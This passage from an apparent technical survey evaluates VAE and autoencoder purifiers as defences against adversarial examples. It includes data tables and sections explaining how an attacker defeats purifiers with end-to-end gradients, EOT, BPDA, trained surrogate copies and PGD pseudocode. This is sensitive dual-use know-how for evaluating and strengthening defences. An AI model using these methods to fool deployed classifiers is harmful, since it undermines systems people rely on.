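| Dataset | Clean, no purifier | Attacked, no purifier | Attacked, Defense-VAE | Attacked, Defense-VAE with joint fine-tuning | Attacked, Defense-GAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 98.1 | 7.6 | 94.9 | 97.6 | 97.4 |
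| Fashion-MNIST | 85.0 | 10.3 | 79.2 | 86.3 | 82.6 |
| CelebA | 95.2 | 5.3 | 91.6 | 94.4 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 78.6 | 5.4 | 44.3 | 50.4 | 41.0 |

On the two greyscale datasets, Defense-VAE performs slightly worse than Defense-GAN until Li and Ji fine-tune the VAE and classifier together. Its clearer advantage is speed. Purifying 1,000 Fashion-MNIST images took 9 seconds with Defense-VAE and 442 with Defense-GAN. For every input, Defense-GAN searches for the code whose generated image is closest to that input, typically with 200 gradient steps from each of ten starting points, while a VAE's encoder finds a code in one pass.

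The fine-tuned result on Fashion-MNIST is odd, because 86.3% under attack is higher than the original classifiers' 85.0% on clean images. Much of the difference comes from one weak classifier, which scored 71.6% on clean images and 77.9% under FGSM after fine-tuning. The extra training from fine-tuning probably explains part of the gain. The VAE may also have picked up the information about the correct label that FGSM perturbations carry. Li and Ji don't say whether they recomputed the attacks against the fine-tuned classifier. If they didn't, the attacker had an outdated copy of the classifier as well as ignoring the VAE.

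PuVAE has a harder task because it trains only on clean images. Hwang and colleagues attacked two classifiers per dataset with FGSM, iterated FGSM (iFGSM), RAND-FGSM and 100 iterations of Carlini-Wagner. They too computed the attacks from the target classifier alone, with ε = 0.3 for the three FGSM variants. With PuVAE, accuracy under attack was 81% to 93% on MNIST and 45% to 81% on Fashion-MNIST. Without it, accuracy was at most 29% on MNIST and 5% on Fashion-MNIST.

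iFGSM did the most damage to the undefended MNIST classifiers, cutting accuracy to 0.04% or less. With PuVAE in front of the classifiers, it was one of the least damaging attacks, leaving accuracy at 92%, while one-step FGSM left 81% for one classifier and 88% for the other. An iterated attack fits its changes closely to one network, and a purifier placed in front of that network can make those changes less effective. An attack's strength against the undefended classifier therefore does not reliably predict its strength against the whole system.

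PuVAE is also faster than Defense-GAN, taking 0.11 seconds to purify a batch of 128 MNIST images, compared with 14.8 seconds. In these runs Defense-GAN reached only 85% to 91% on MNIST, below the 97.4% that Li and Ji quote for it. Hwang and colleagues used different classifiers and targeted their FGSM attacks at a randomly chosen wrong class, so small differences between the two papers mean little.

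An earlier VAE defence, described by Luo and Pfister (2018) in *Adversarial Defense of Image Classification Using a Variational Auto-Encoder*, also trained only on clean images. They state that their attacker has the classifier's parameters but does not know about the defence. They measure a perturbation by its ℓ2 length as a share of the image's length. On MNIST, FGSM perturbations of 26% lowered accuracy from 99% to 41%, and the VAE raised it to about 85%. JPEG compression, which discards fine detail and needs no training, raised it to 51%.

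### Colour photographs

All three purifiers do much worse on CIFAR-10. With ε = 0.06 for the FGSM variants, accuracy with PuVAE was between 32% and 36%, while the classifiers alone scored 80% and 82% on clean images.

Hwang and colleagues remark only that accuracy on CIFAR-10 is low overall. The errors are more likely to come from PuVAE's reconstruction than from the adversarial perturbations, because accuracy varied by less than five points across attacks and classifiers, compared with 35 points on Fashion-MNIST. If the perturbations were causing most of the errors, changing the attack should make more difference than that, whereas poor reconstruction would harm every image to a similar degree.

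PuVAE compresses 3,072 pixel values into 32 numbers, and its training favours typical members of a class over faithful copies. The digit 7 has a typical form, but dogs vary so much in pose, colour and background that an average of many dogs is a blur. PuVAE also chooses among its ten candidate reconstructions by pixel distance, and in a photograph much of that distance comes from the background.

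The size of the FGSM perturbations can't fully explain Defense-VAE's 44%. Li and Ji also used ε = 0.3 on CIFAR-10, which is nearly ten times the common budget of 8/255 and enough to damage a photograph visibly. But the Carlini-Wagner attack, which looks for small changes, also left an average of 44%.

In *Trans-defense*, Pramanick, Bansal and colleagues (2025) describe a denoiser that does much better than the VAEs on CIFAR-10. It uses transformer layers to process the image and its fine detail at several scales, without compressing everything into one small code. They describe no attack through the denoiser. Under four gradient attacks with ε = 0.05, accuracy was between 69% and 75% with the original classifier and about 84% after they retrained the classifier on denoised images, compared with a clean baseline of 92%. The comparison with the VAE papers is rough because the classifiers differ,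 but it suggests that the small code is a large part of the VAE's difficulty with photographs.

Luo and Pfister had slightly better results on CIFAR-10 when the perturbations were small. With perturbations 1% of the image's length, FGSM left the undefended classifier with 50% accuracy, and the VAE raised this to 71%. With perturbations of 20%, the VAE raised accuracy only from 9% to 23%. JPEG compression did nearly as well, with 64% and 20%.

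They also tried 1,000 larger photographs, each 299 by 299 pixels, from a 2017 competition. Training a VAE on whole images of that size would have taken too long, so theirs reconstructs each image in patches and averages the overlaps. Under the weakest FGSM attack, the best single VAE reached 80%, an average of four VAEs reached 85%, and JPEG reached 86%. Under the strongest, the best VAE reached 56% and JPEG, at a coarser setting, reached 55%. The VAE had an advantage here too, because its training patches came from the same 1,000 photographs.

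JPEG compression has no model of what dogs or cars look like, so it can't project an image back onto a surface of plausible photographs. If it blocks a classifier-only attack about as well as a VAE does, the VAE's success is weak evidence that it performs that projection. On MNIST, where the VAE did much better than JPEG, the learned model does seem to help.

### Attacks outside the training set

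The high averages for Defense-VAE depend on the defender having anticipated the attack. In the test described earlier, leaving Carlini-Wagner out of training cut the worst-affected classifier's accuracy on Fashion-MNIST from 86% to 31%, and adding DeepFool to the training attacks brought it back to 85%. Li and Ji had retrained these classifiers on the VAE's reconstructions, so the original classifiers might have done worse. The attacker in this test knew nothing about the VAE and only used a method that the defender had not prepared for.

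Li and Ji's black-box test also suggests that the VAE had specialised. The attacker labels 150 test images with the target classifier alone, trains a substitute on them, and runs FGSM on the substitute, so this attack ignores the purifier too. Defense-VAE beats Defense-GAN, with an average accuracy of 77% against 49% on Fashion-MNIST.

Without a defence, the black-box attack is weaker than FGSM applied directly to the target classifier. Average accuracy on Fashion-MNIST is 27% under the black-box attack and 11% under the direct one. With Defense-VAE, the black-box attack is the stronger of the two, with an average accuracy of 77% compared with 82% under the direct attack. On CIFAR-10, the two classifiers that faced both attacks averaged 35% under the black-box attack and 46% under the direct one.

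If both attacks used the same ε, the most likely explanation for the gap is that the VAE had learned to undo perturbations built from the target classifier's gradients and was worse at undoing those built from another network's. On MNIST, accuracy was about 98% under both attacks.

### The same test in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still evaluate autoencoder purifiers this way. A recent example is *Causal AI-Driven Secure mmWave Beam Alignment with Defensive Variational Autoencoders* (Khan, Abdallah and colleagues, 2026), which studies how a millimetre-wave base station aims a narrow radio beam at each phone. A VAE with a code of 8 numbers cleans 13 signal-strength measurements, and a network then uses them to pick one of 128 beams.

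The attacker takes a single step of a chosen ℓ2 length along the gradient of the beam classifier's loss. Khan and colleagues trained the VAE on perturbations from the same formula. They call an attacker who knows the classifier but not the VAE "semi-white box", and one who knows both "white-box". They test only the first kind, although they label it "white-box" in their main results table.

Without an attack or a purifier, the classifier picks the best beam 90.3% of the time. Its accuracy under attack, in per cent, was as follows:

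| Perturbation length, as a share of the signal's | No purifier | VAE | VAE with joint fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 79.5 | 85.2 | 90.2 |
| 32% | 45.5 | 83.2 | 87.4 |
| 100% | 4.7 | 72.4 | 85.4 |

According to the abstract, the defence sustains 85% accuracy across perturbation sizes. In the table, this holds for the fine-tuned system, but the VAE on its own drops to 72% when the perturbation is as large as the signal, which is still far above 5%.

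Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic (2026), in *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers*, defend a network that recognises six types of radio waveform. They call their attacks white-box, but the loss in their formula depends on the classifier's weights, not the purifier's. At ε = 0.1, accuracy through an ordinary VAE was 84% under FGSM and 54% under PGD. The iterated attack, PGD, therefore transferred better through the purifier than the one-step attack, FGSM, which is the opposite of the result with PuVAE.

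Garuso and Kokalj-Filipovic also tested a vector-quantised VAE, which replaces each piece of the code with an entry from a learned list of 128. It kept accuracy above 95% for small to medium perturbations. This is a large gain over the ordinary VAE, but only against attacks that ignore both VAEs.

*Defending Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Perturbations through Quantum Autoencoders*, by Andrews, Sanjaya and Mishra (2026), compares an ordinary autoencoder with one built as a quantum circuit. Both train on clean images, and the FGSM and PGD attacks target the classifier. Under FGSM with ε = 0.3 on MNIST, one of the classifiers scored 15% with the ordinary autoencoder and 22% with the quantum one.

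Andrews and colleagues report a score of 78% for a version that can refuse to classify suspicious images, but they count a refusal as correct whenever the classifier would have been wrong. Of 8,000 attacked images, the system accepted and correctly labelled 494, or about 6%. The 78% is therefore not comparable with the accuracies of purifiers that have to label every image, although refusing an adversarial image may be the right response.

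The weakest test is in *Autoencoder-Based Denoising Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Object Detection*, by Song, Kim and colleagues (2025). They added Perlin noise, a smooth random pattern from computer graphics, to photographs of vehicles. Generating this noise requires no gradients from any model. It lowered the detector's score for finding and labelling objects from 0.289 to 0.164, and a small autoencoder raised the score only to 0.170. Song and colleagues say they did not address attackers who know about the autoencoder.

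### Which attackers does this stop?

Some real attackers don't know that a purifier is there. A company might put a secret filter in front of a publicly available classifier, and an attacker who downloaded that classifier would then compute the same attacks as in these experiments. Khan and colleagues similarly argue that a base station's classifier may be public or follow a standard design, though they consider an attacker without even that much knowledge the most likely in practice. The results on digits, clothing, faces and radio signals are good evidence that a VAE helps against such attackers, at least when their perturbations resemble those in its training set.

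However, the size of the improvement overstates the strength of the defence. *VideoPure* (2025), a paper on purifying video, notes that attacks made without knowledge of a defence are strong against an undefended classifier but lose much of their effect against a defended one. These are transfer attacks from the bare classifier to the whole system, and even a crude filter such as JPEG compression can weaken them. If accuracy on the same adversarial images is 5% without the defence and 80% with it, only the undefended system was tested against an attack designed for it.

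Comparing a purifier with adversarial training can be unfair when the attack ignores the purifier. An adversarially trained classifier has no separate filter, so anyone who computes gradients on it is attacking the whole defence. The purifier can score higher simply because its attacker had less information.

The black-box experiments also don't test an attacker who sends images to the complete system and trains a substitute on its outputs. That substitute would imitate the purifier and classifier together, and the attacker wouldn't need to know that a purifier exists. Li and Ji train their substitute on the bare classifier's outputs, and Khan and colleagues train theirs on clean samples from the classifier's training data. The evidence of protection against transferred attacks therefore covers only substitutes for the classifier.

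### The cost on clean images

Most images that reach a deployed classifier are not adversarial, and the purifier processes those too. Neither Li and Ji nor Hwang and colleagues report accuracy on clean images that have passed through their VAE. The "No Attack" columns in their tables give the accuracy of the classifier without the VAE.

Losing accuracy on clean images is a particular concern for Defense-VAE, because it was trained only on adversarial inputs and so never learned to leave a clean image unchanged. To avoid this problem, Khan and colleagues trained on both clean and perturbed measurements, and they report no loss on clean inputs. Their black-box results leave some doubt. With the VAE but no fine-tuning, accuracy stays between 87.3% and 87.5% at all three perturbation sizes, about three points below the clean baseline. Since making the perturbation ten times longer has almost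 no effect, the reconstruction itself may be causing the loss.

Purifying simple greyscale images can have little effect on clean accuracy. Andrews and colleagues found that it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point on MNIST and lowered it by about one or two points on Fashion-MNIST. But their classifiers were weak, with clean accuracies of 81% to 85% on MNIST, so they may not have relied on the detail that an autoencoder removes.

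Photographs probably lose much more. Under the mildest attack that Luo and Pfister tabulate on CIFAR-10, accuracy through the VAE was 71%, compared with 87% for the bare classifier on clean images. Some of that gap is due to the attack, but reconstruction quality also matters. On larger photographs, adding a filter to smooth the seams between patches raised accuracy by roughly ten points on both clean and attacked images. They also found that settings which preserve more of the picture tend to preserve more of the perturbation, so a designer can't improve the defence just by making reconstructions sharper.

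A rough calculation shows when the trade is worth making. Suppose Defense-VAE gives the same accuracy d on clean images as on attacked ones, which is a guess in the absence of a measurement. Let c be the bare classifier's clean accuracy and a its accuracy under attack. The VAE then raises overall accuracy only if the share of inputs that are adversarial is more than

(c − d) / (c − a)

With Li and Ji's averages, before any fine-tuning, this threshold is about 3% on MNIST, 8% on Fashion-MNIST and 47% on CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-10, the classifier would therefore get more images right without the VAE unless nearly half of them were adversarial. However, the formula counts all errors equally, and a defender may reasonably accept many ordinary mistakes to prevent one successful attack.

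## How does an attacker back-propagate through a purifier?

An attacker who has copies of both the purifier P and the classifier f can treat f(P(x)) as one neural network and run standard attacks on it. These attacks need the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels of the unpurified image, which the attacker computes with the chain rule.

### The gradient, stage by stage

Let u = P(x) be the purified image, and let J_P(x) be the purifier's Jacobian at x. Then

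∇ₓ L(f(P(x)), y) = J_P(x)ᵀ g, where g = ∇ᵤ L(f(u), y) at u = P(x)

The vector g is the classifier's gradient, evaluated at the purified image. Multiplying it by the purifier's transposed Jacobian converts it from a desired change in the purified image into a change in the image the attacker controls. A classifier-only attacker leaves out the Jacobian and evaluates the classifier's gradient at x, which the classifier never receives.

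In a VAE purifier, P(x) = D(z), where D is the decoder and z = μ(x) + σ(x)·n is the code, with n drawn from a standard Gaussian. The calculation runs backwards through four stages:

1. Classifier: back-propagate the loss to the pixels of the purified image. This gives g, with one number per pixel.
2. Decoder: compute a = J_D(z)ᵀ g. This has one number per code dimension, the rate at which the loss rises as that part of the code rises.
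3. Random draw: the derivatives of z are 1 for μ and n for σ, so the error signal is a for μ and n·a for σ.
4. Encoder: compute J_μ(x)ᵀ a + J_σ(x)ᵀ (n·a), which is the gradient with respect to the original pixels.

In the earlier example with μ = 1, σ = 0.5 and n = −0.4, suppose the loss rises by 3 per unit of z. The error signals are 3 for μ and −1.2 for σ. If brightening one pixel raises μ at a rate of 0.2 and σ at a rate of 0.1, the gradient for that pixel is 0.2 × 3 − 0.1 × 1.2 = 0.48.

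Back-propagation computes the product J_P(x)ᵀ g directly in one backward pass, so the attacker never has to write down J_P, which would have about 9.4 million entries for a CIFAR-10 image. A VAE purifies an image in one pass, which was its main advantage over Defense-GAN, but this also means that attacking it takes little compute.

The narrow code helps the attacker in another way. For a fixed draw n, the purifier's output depends only on the code, which has 128 numbers in Defense-VAE, so the Jacobian has rank 128 at most. Near any MNIST image, at least 656 of the 784 independent input directions therefore have no effect on the output. A classifier-only attack may use much of its perturbation budget on those directions, while the end-to-end gradient has no component along them.

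### The attack loop

PGD against the whole system looks like this for an ℓ∞ budget:

```
given: image x, label y, encoder (μ, σ), decoder D, classifier f,
       budget ε, step size α, number of steps T, noise draws per step K

x_adv ← x + uniform noise in [−ε, ε], clipped to [0, 1]
repeat T times:
    G ← 0
    repeat K times:
        n ← new draw from a standard Gaussian
        z ← μ(x_adv) + σ(x_adv) · n
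        loss ← L(f(D(z)), y)
        G ← G + gradient of loss with respect to x_adv
    x_adv ← x_adv + α · sign(G)
    clip x_adv to [x − ε, x + ε], then to [0, 1]
return x_adv
```

Replacing f(D(z)) with f(x_adv) turns this back into the classifier-only attack. The budget limits the change to the image before purification, and nothing limits how much the purified image may change.

The Carlini-Wagner attack needs an equally small edit. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, attacked APE-GAN, a purifier trained on FGSM examples, by writing its network G into the loss:

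max( maxᵢ≠ₜ Zᵢ(G(x′)) − Zₜ(G(x′)), 0 )

They left the rest of the attack unchanged.

An attacker still has to run the attack for enough steps to converge. Carlini and colleagues suggest doubling the number of steps and checking that the success rate doesn't rise. They say that gradient attacks on CIFAR-10 with ε = 8/255 usually converge within 100 or 1,000 steps.

### Why training guarantees that the gradient exists

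Suppose a layer multiplies its input h by a weight matrix W, and an error signal e arrives at its output. Back-propagation computes the weight gradient e·hᵀ and the input gradient Wᵀe, which the layer below needs to train its own weights. Training therefore already computes an input gradient at every layer except the first, where the input is the image and training doesn't need one. The attacker computes Wᵀe at that layer too, which gives the gradient for the image.

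In a VAE, the reparameterisation trick already carries gradients across the random draw, which could otherwise break this chain. The classifier was also trained by back-propagation, so it passes gradients back to its input.

*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) states that when a purifier is smooth and differentiable, computing gradients through the purifier and classifier together is often enough to defeat it. Training a purifier by backpropagation requires it to have a gradient, but doesn't rule out gradient masking. It also doesn't guarantee a gradient through steps that the designer adds after training, such as rounding the output to whole pixel values.

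### When the purifier draws a random code

Some VAE purifiers decode the mean code μ(x) at test time, so the attacker can set the sampling noise n to 0 and compute the exact gradient. Others, such as PuVAE, still sample the code at random. The same image then gives a slightly different reconstruction each time, so a perturbation fitted to one sample may fail on the next.

The standard remedy is expectation over transformation (EOT), which raises the average loss over the purifier's randomness:

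∇ₓ E[ L(f(D(μ(x) + σ(x)·n)), y) ] = E[ ∇ₓ L(f(D(μ(x) + σ(x)·n)), y) ]

The gradient can move inside the average because the distribution of n does not depend on x. Kingma and Welling's training method relies on the same property. In practice the attacker draws several values of n, computes a gradient for each and adds up the gradients, as in the inner loop above.

EOT began as a way to fool classifiers in the physical world. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) used it in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* to make a 3D-printed turtle that a classifier would label "rifle" from many angles. They sampled new viewpoints, distances and lighting at each step as they optimised the turtle's surface pattern. An attacker facing a purifier samples the random code instead of the viewpoint.

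The new draws matter because perturbations can overfit to a fixed set. One defence in the case study by Athalye and colleagues resized and padded each image at random. Its designers had tested it with an attack averaged over a small, fixed set of resizing and padding patterns, and the perturbations overfitted to those patterns. An attack with full EOT broke the defence.

Attacks usually use a modest number of draws per step. Athalye and colleagues found that ten were enough against a defence that randomly switches off neurons. The attacks in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* use 20 draws in each of 200 steps, or 4,000 gradient computations per image. Averaging 20 draws makes the random error in the gradient about 4.5 times smaller than with a single draw. An attack on a VAE that adds little noise to its code should need fewer draws.

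An attacker might save time by using the mean code even when the purifier samples. This drops the σ term from the gradient. Khan and Storkey (2022), in *Adversarial robustness of VAEs through the lens of local geometry*, show what that term contributes. For a small change v to the image, the average squared movement of the code, with the noise held fixed during the change, is

‖J_μ v‖² + ‖J_σ v‖²

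Using the mean alone ignores how σ changes with the input, so it can underestimate how much an input change disturbs the latent code. If σ barely varies from image to image, this omission makes little difference.

An attack on a random purifier may fail for reasons other than the randomness. To check, Carlini and colleagues advise fixing the noise at one value and attacking again. If the attack still fails, it probably contains a mistake. If it succeeds, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and watch the success rate fall.

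### When a step has no useful derivative

Rounding has a derivative of zero almost everywhere, so it blocks the error signal completely. Backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA) avoids this by running the real step on the forward pass and using the derivative of a smooth substitute on the backward pass, where the substitute only has to resemble the real step.

A purifier's output should look like its input, so the simplest stand-in for a whole purifier is the identity function. Its Jacobian is the identity matrix, so the attacker uses g itself as the gradient. The attacker still runs the real purifier after each step and recomputes g at the new purified image, so this isn't quite a classifier-only attack. In AdverTorch, an attack library described in *advertorch v0.1* (2019), wrapping a purifier this way takes one line of code.

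Using the stand-in in both the forward and backward passes works much worse than using it only in the backward pass. Athalye and colleagues tried this on two defences and found it completely ineffective against one and many times less effective against the other. With the real purifier in the forward pass, errors in individual gradients can average out over many steps, although the attack usually needs more steps.

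An attacker needs BPDA for only a few parts of a VAE purifier. One is the codebook lookup in a vector-quantised VAE, because the lookup has no useful derivative. The usual training method already copies the gradient across the lookup as if it were the identity, so the designer and the attacker use much the same approximation.

PuVAE chooses one of ten reconstructions. While the choice stays the same, the attacker can differentiate through the chosen reconstruction, but this gradient contains no information about how to change the choice. To get that information, the attacker could add a loss term that rewards moving the input nearer to the reconstruction for a wrong label. The attacker could also use a weighted average of all ten reconstructions in the backward pass, with larger weights for those nearer the input.

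BPDA can also save computation. A diffusion purifier runs a denoising network many times, and computing the exact gradient through all those runs takes a lot of time and memory. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) therefore replaces the purifier with the identity function in the backward pass. *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* instead differentiates through a process with fewer denoising runs when the full one doesn't fit in memory.

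For an ordinary VAE, the true gradient should be the first choice. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) explains that if a model's gradients are sound, PGD through the full model should do at least as well as BPDA. Its experiment supported this, but on only two images. In *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, attacks that differentiated through the purifier, or a shortened version of it, beat BPDA on all four purifiers compared. An evaluation that uses only identity BPDA may therefore overstate robustness.

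### When the purifier's weights are secret

If a defender publishes the classifier but keeps the purifier private, the attacker can train a similar purifier, run the end-to-end attack through it, and submit the result to the real system.

Carlini and Wagner used this method against MagNet, a 2017 defence by Meng and Chen that uses autoencoders in two ways. A detector rejects an input that its autoencoder reconstructs badly, and a reformer passes its reconstruction of the input to the classifier. Meng and Chen assumed that the attacker would know the classifier's weights but not those of the autoencoders. They also trained several reformers and picked one at random, so that the attacker wouldn't know which was in use.

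Carlini and Wagner trained 32 autoencoders, different from the 16 that the defender would use. Their attack minimised the size of the change to the image plus two sums over these autoencoders. The first sum was the usual Carlini-Wagner loss, computed through each reformer. The second added a penalty for every detector that would have rejected the image.

The attackers set κ = 1, so the wrong class had to win by a margin, and made their own detectors stricter than the defender's, rejecting 1% of clean images instead of 0.1%. Both choices made the adversarial images more likely to transfer. Optimising against many copies also favours changes that exploit what the copies share, because exploiting a quirk of one network lowers only one of the 32 loss terms. The attack fooled the real MagNet almost every time.

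To train a copy of the purifier, the attacker needs suitable training data and a rough idea of the architecture. A purifier that trains as quickly as Defense-VAE takes little computation to copy. Carlini and Wagner therefore recommend that anyone who claims a defence is secure when its weights are secret should test it with a copy of the defence, not only with examples transferred from the undefended classifier.

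### A worked example with two features

A toy system small enough to solve by hand shows how much a classifier-only test can mislead. Each input has two independent features with mean zero, x₁ with variance 1 and x₂ with variance 0.01. The purifier learns to remove noise with variance 0.25 from each.

The best linear denoiser multiplies each feature by its variance divided by the sum of its variance and the noise variance. This gives 1/1.25 = 0.8 for x₁ and 0.01/0.26 = 0.0385 for x₂. The noise is much larger than the normal variation in x₂, so the denoiser removes nearly all of that feature.

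The classifier computes the score x₁ + 10·x₂ and chooses the class by its sign. On clean data the two terms have the same standard deviation, so both matter equally. The input under attack is (1, 0), which has a score of 1. The attacker wants to reduce the score to zero with the smallest ℓ2 change.

For a linear score, the distance to the boundary is the starting score divided by the amount that the score falls per unit of movement:

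- Without a purifier, the gradient is (1, 10), with length √101 = 10.05. The distance is 1/10.05 = 0.0995.
- With the purifier, the score becomes 0.8·x₁ + 0.385·x₂, which is 0.8 at the input. A unit step along the old attack direction changes the features by (−0.0995, −0.995) and lowers this score by 0.462. The distance is 0.8/0.462 = 1.73.
- The chain rule multiplies (1, 10) by the purifier's factors to give the end-to-end gradient (0.8, 0.385), with length 0.888. The distance along this gradient is 0.8/0.888 = 0.90.

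Even an attacker with full knowledge of the system has to move the input about nine times as far with the purifier as without it. But the classifier-only test gives a gain of more than seventeenfold, nearly double the true figure. With an ℓ2 budget of 1, this input would pass that test, but an end-to-end attack would change its label.

The classifier-only attack mainly changes x₂, moving it by 1.72, but the purifier shrinks this change to 0.07. The end-to-end attack relies more on x₁, moving it by 0.81 and x₂ by 0.39, because the purifier has to preserve most of x₁ to reconstruct clean inputs.

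The same example gives a rough test of two methods described above. A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so identity BPDA uses (1, 10), the same direction as the classifier-only attack, and finds the same distance of 1.73. A trained copy does much better, even if it is inaccurate. If the attacker wrongly assumes a noise variance of 0.5, the copy's factors are 0.667 and 0.0196, and the resulting direction crosses the real system's boundary at 0.91, only about 1% further than with the true weights.

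Under an ℓ∞ budget, the classifier-only and end-to-end attacks are the same, because they use only the signs of their gradients, which match for (1, 10) and (0.8, 0.385). The distance is 0.68 for both attacks, compared with 0.09 for the undefended classifier. A purifier that mixes pixels, as any deep autoencoder does, can change the signs and make the two attacks differ.

The purifier achieves the ninefold gain by nearly deleting a feature that the classifier uses, which also disrupts the classification of clean inputs. If both features are Gaussian, adding the purifier changes the classifier's label on about 23% of them.

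### Purifiers that stretch some directions

The toy purifier shrinks every change to its input by a factor of at least 1.25. The Jacobian of a deep encoder and decoder varies from image to image and can enlarge some changes.

*Generalization in diffusion models arises from geometry-adaptive harmonic representations* (2023) describes a deep denoiser as multiplying an image's components by separate factors, as the linear toy purifier does, except that both the factors and the directions of the components depend on the image. A denoiser with low error has small factors in most directions, so it removes most random changes. The attacker looks for the directions where the factors are larger.

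Even an ideal denoiser can have factors above 1. By the covariance rule that Manor and Michaeli state, each factor is the variance of the remaining uncertainty divided by the variance of the noise. For x₁, this is 0.2 / 0.25 = 0.8. With Gaussian data, the remaining variance is always smaller than the noise variance, so the factor stays below 1. With other data, the remaining variance can exceed the noise variance, giving a factor above 1, as with the black-or-white pixel described earlier.

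A trained purifier can also amplify changes that were absent from its training data. Suppose we add a third feature, x₃, which is always zero in clean data and ignored by the classifier, and the purifier adds 10·x₃ to its first output. Training only on clean inputs, as with PuVAE, would not penalise this term, because it is zero on all of the training data.

The classifier-only attack does not change x₃, so it still finds a distance of 1.73. The end-to-end gradient is now (0.8, 0.385, 10), and the distance along it is 0.08. With no purifier, the distance for the classifier is 0.0995, so adding the purifier has made the system easier to attack. The classifier-only attack overstates the distance by a factor of more than 20.

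Training on noise discourages such a leak because random values of x₃ would spoil the reconstruction, but it doesn't limit the response in any single direction.

Khan and Storkey computed the direction in which a small input change moves a real VAE's code furthest, then shifted images of digits and clothing along it. Steps of about 0.52 and 0.74 left the images looking much the same but changed the reconstructions substantially. These VAEs were not trained as denoisers, so a denoising VAE's reconstructions might change less. *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the Robustness of Variational Autoencoders* (2020) also links robustness to an encoder with a small Jacobian and large variances.

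APE-GAN was trained to remove perturbations, but an end-to-end attack still made it enlarge them. Carlini and Wagner measured an average distance of 4.3 between the original and adversarial images, and 5.8 between the originals and the purified versions. Faint lines in the adversarial images became more pronounced after purification. Some of the 5.8 may be ordinary reconstruction error, which would also affect a clean image, so the figures don't isolate how much APE-GAN enlarged the perturbations.

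A defender can look for stretching without building the full Jacobian J. *Jacobian-Aware Posterior Sampling for Inverse Problems* (2025) uses power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a random direction v by J and then by Jᵀ, rescaling it to length 1 each time. v converges to the direction that the denoiser stretches most at the image being tested. The paper calls the result an upper bound on the denoiser's Lipschitz constant, its greatest stretch anywhere, but measurements at particular images can only give a lower bound. Graikos and colleagues avoid back-propagation by estimating Jv from two forward passes, as (P(x + δv) − P(x))/δ for a small δ.

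For diffusion purifiers with their randomness fixed, *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) finds that robustness depends mainly on how strongly the purifier compresses the space of images. The largest stretch alone can be a misleading measure, because it may lie in a direction that the classifier ignores. The product J_P(x)ᵀ g depends on both networks, but it is accurate only near x, so the attack loop has to recompute it as the image changes.

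## How much robustness is left after an end-to-end attack?

End-to-end attacks on denoisers predate VAE purifiers. In *Towards Deep Neural Network Architectures Robust to Adversarial Examples*, published four years before Defense-VAE, Gu and Rigazio (2014) put autoencoders in front of four small MNIST classifiers and attacked each pair as one network. The autoencoders repaired nearly all the adversarial examples made in advance, but every pair was easier to attack than its classifier alone.

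### Denoisers that weaken the classifier

Each autoencoder compressed the 784 pixels of an image through a layer of 128 numbers. Gu and Rigazio trained each one to turn adversarial images back into the originals and to leave clean images unchanged. On stored adversarial examples, the classifiers alone had error rates of 99.6% to 100%. With the matching autoencoder in front, error rates fell to between 2.2% and 2.7%. When the examples came from a different classifier, error rates stayed below 10%.

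They then computed new adversarial examples through the autoencoder and classifier together. The table gives the average size of the change the attack needed.

| MNIST classifier | Alone | With autoencoder |
|---|---|---|
| Two hidden layers of 100 units | 0.084 | 0.049 |
| Two hidden layers of 200 units | 0.087 | 0.051 |
| Classifier built on autoencoder features | 0.098 | 0.043 |
| Convolutional network | 0.095 | 0.038 |

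The printed formula for these values is the mean squared change per pixel, but their size fits a root mean square better. If they are root mean squares, the ℓ2 norm of the change for the convolutional network fell from about 2.7 to about 1.1.

Gu and Rigazio also trained a standard denoising autoencoder on Gaussian noise, which is closer to a denoising VAE trained on noise. With σ = 0.1, it cut errors on the stored examples to between 4.9% and 11.5%. They report that it has the same weakness to end-to-end attacks, but give no distances for it.

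They attribute this to the autoencoder being trained without any knowledge of the classification task, which leaves it with more "blind-spots" with respect to that task. For the noise-trained version, their explanation is imperfect training. Both explanations fit the earlier point that the reconstruction loss penalises only average error.

If the only problem were that the denoiser is trained without the classifier, a denoiser trained through the classifier should do better. The high-level representation guided denoiser (HGD), which Liao and colleagues published in 2018, is trained this way. Its loss compares the classifier's internal features for the denoised image with those for the clean image, so it penalizes errors more when they change those features more.

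Athalye and Carlini (2018), in *On the Robustness of the CVPR 2018 White-Box Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested HGD on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They ran ordinary PGD through the denoiser and classifier with an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, smaller than in the original tests. Accuracy still fell to 0%, and when they picked a wrong class in advance, the attack made the classifier output that class every time.

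HGD has no random step and is differentiable throughout, so the attack needed no special technique. Liao and colleagues had acknowledged that their tests assumed an attacker unaware of the denoiser. The adversarial examples used to train HGD also came from attacks on the classifier alone. Using the classifier's features to guide training did not prepare the denoiser for perturbations aimed at the denoiser itself.

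### Purifiers that add a little distance

The results against APE-GAN and MagNet were less one-sided. Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 test images from each dataset, targeting a randomly chosen wrong class for each image. They attacked the whole APE-GAN system directly, and for MagNet they used 32 autoencoders they had trained themselves. The distances are average ℓ2 lengths.

| Purifier | Dataset | Attack success | Distance, classifier alone | Distance, with purifier |
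|---|---|---|---|---|
| APE-GAN | MNIST | 100% | 2.04 | 2.17 |
| APE-GAN | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| MagNet | MNIST | 99% | 1.64 | 2.25 |
| MagNet | CIFAR-10 | 100% | 0.30 | 0.45 |

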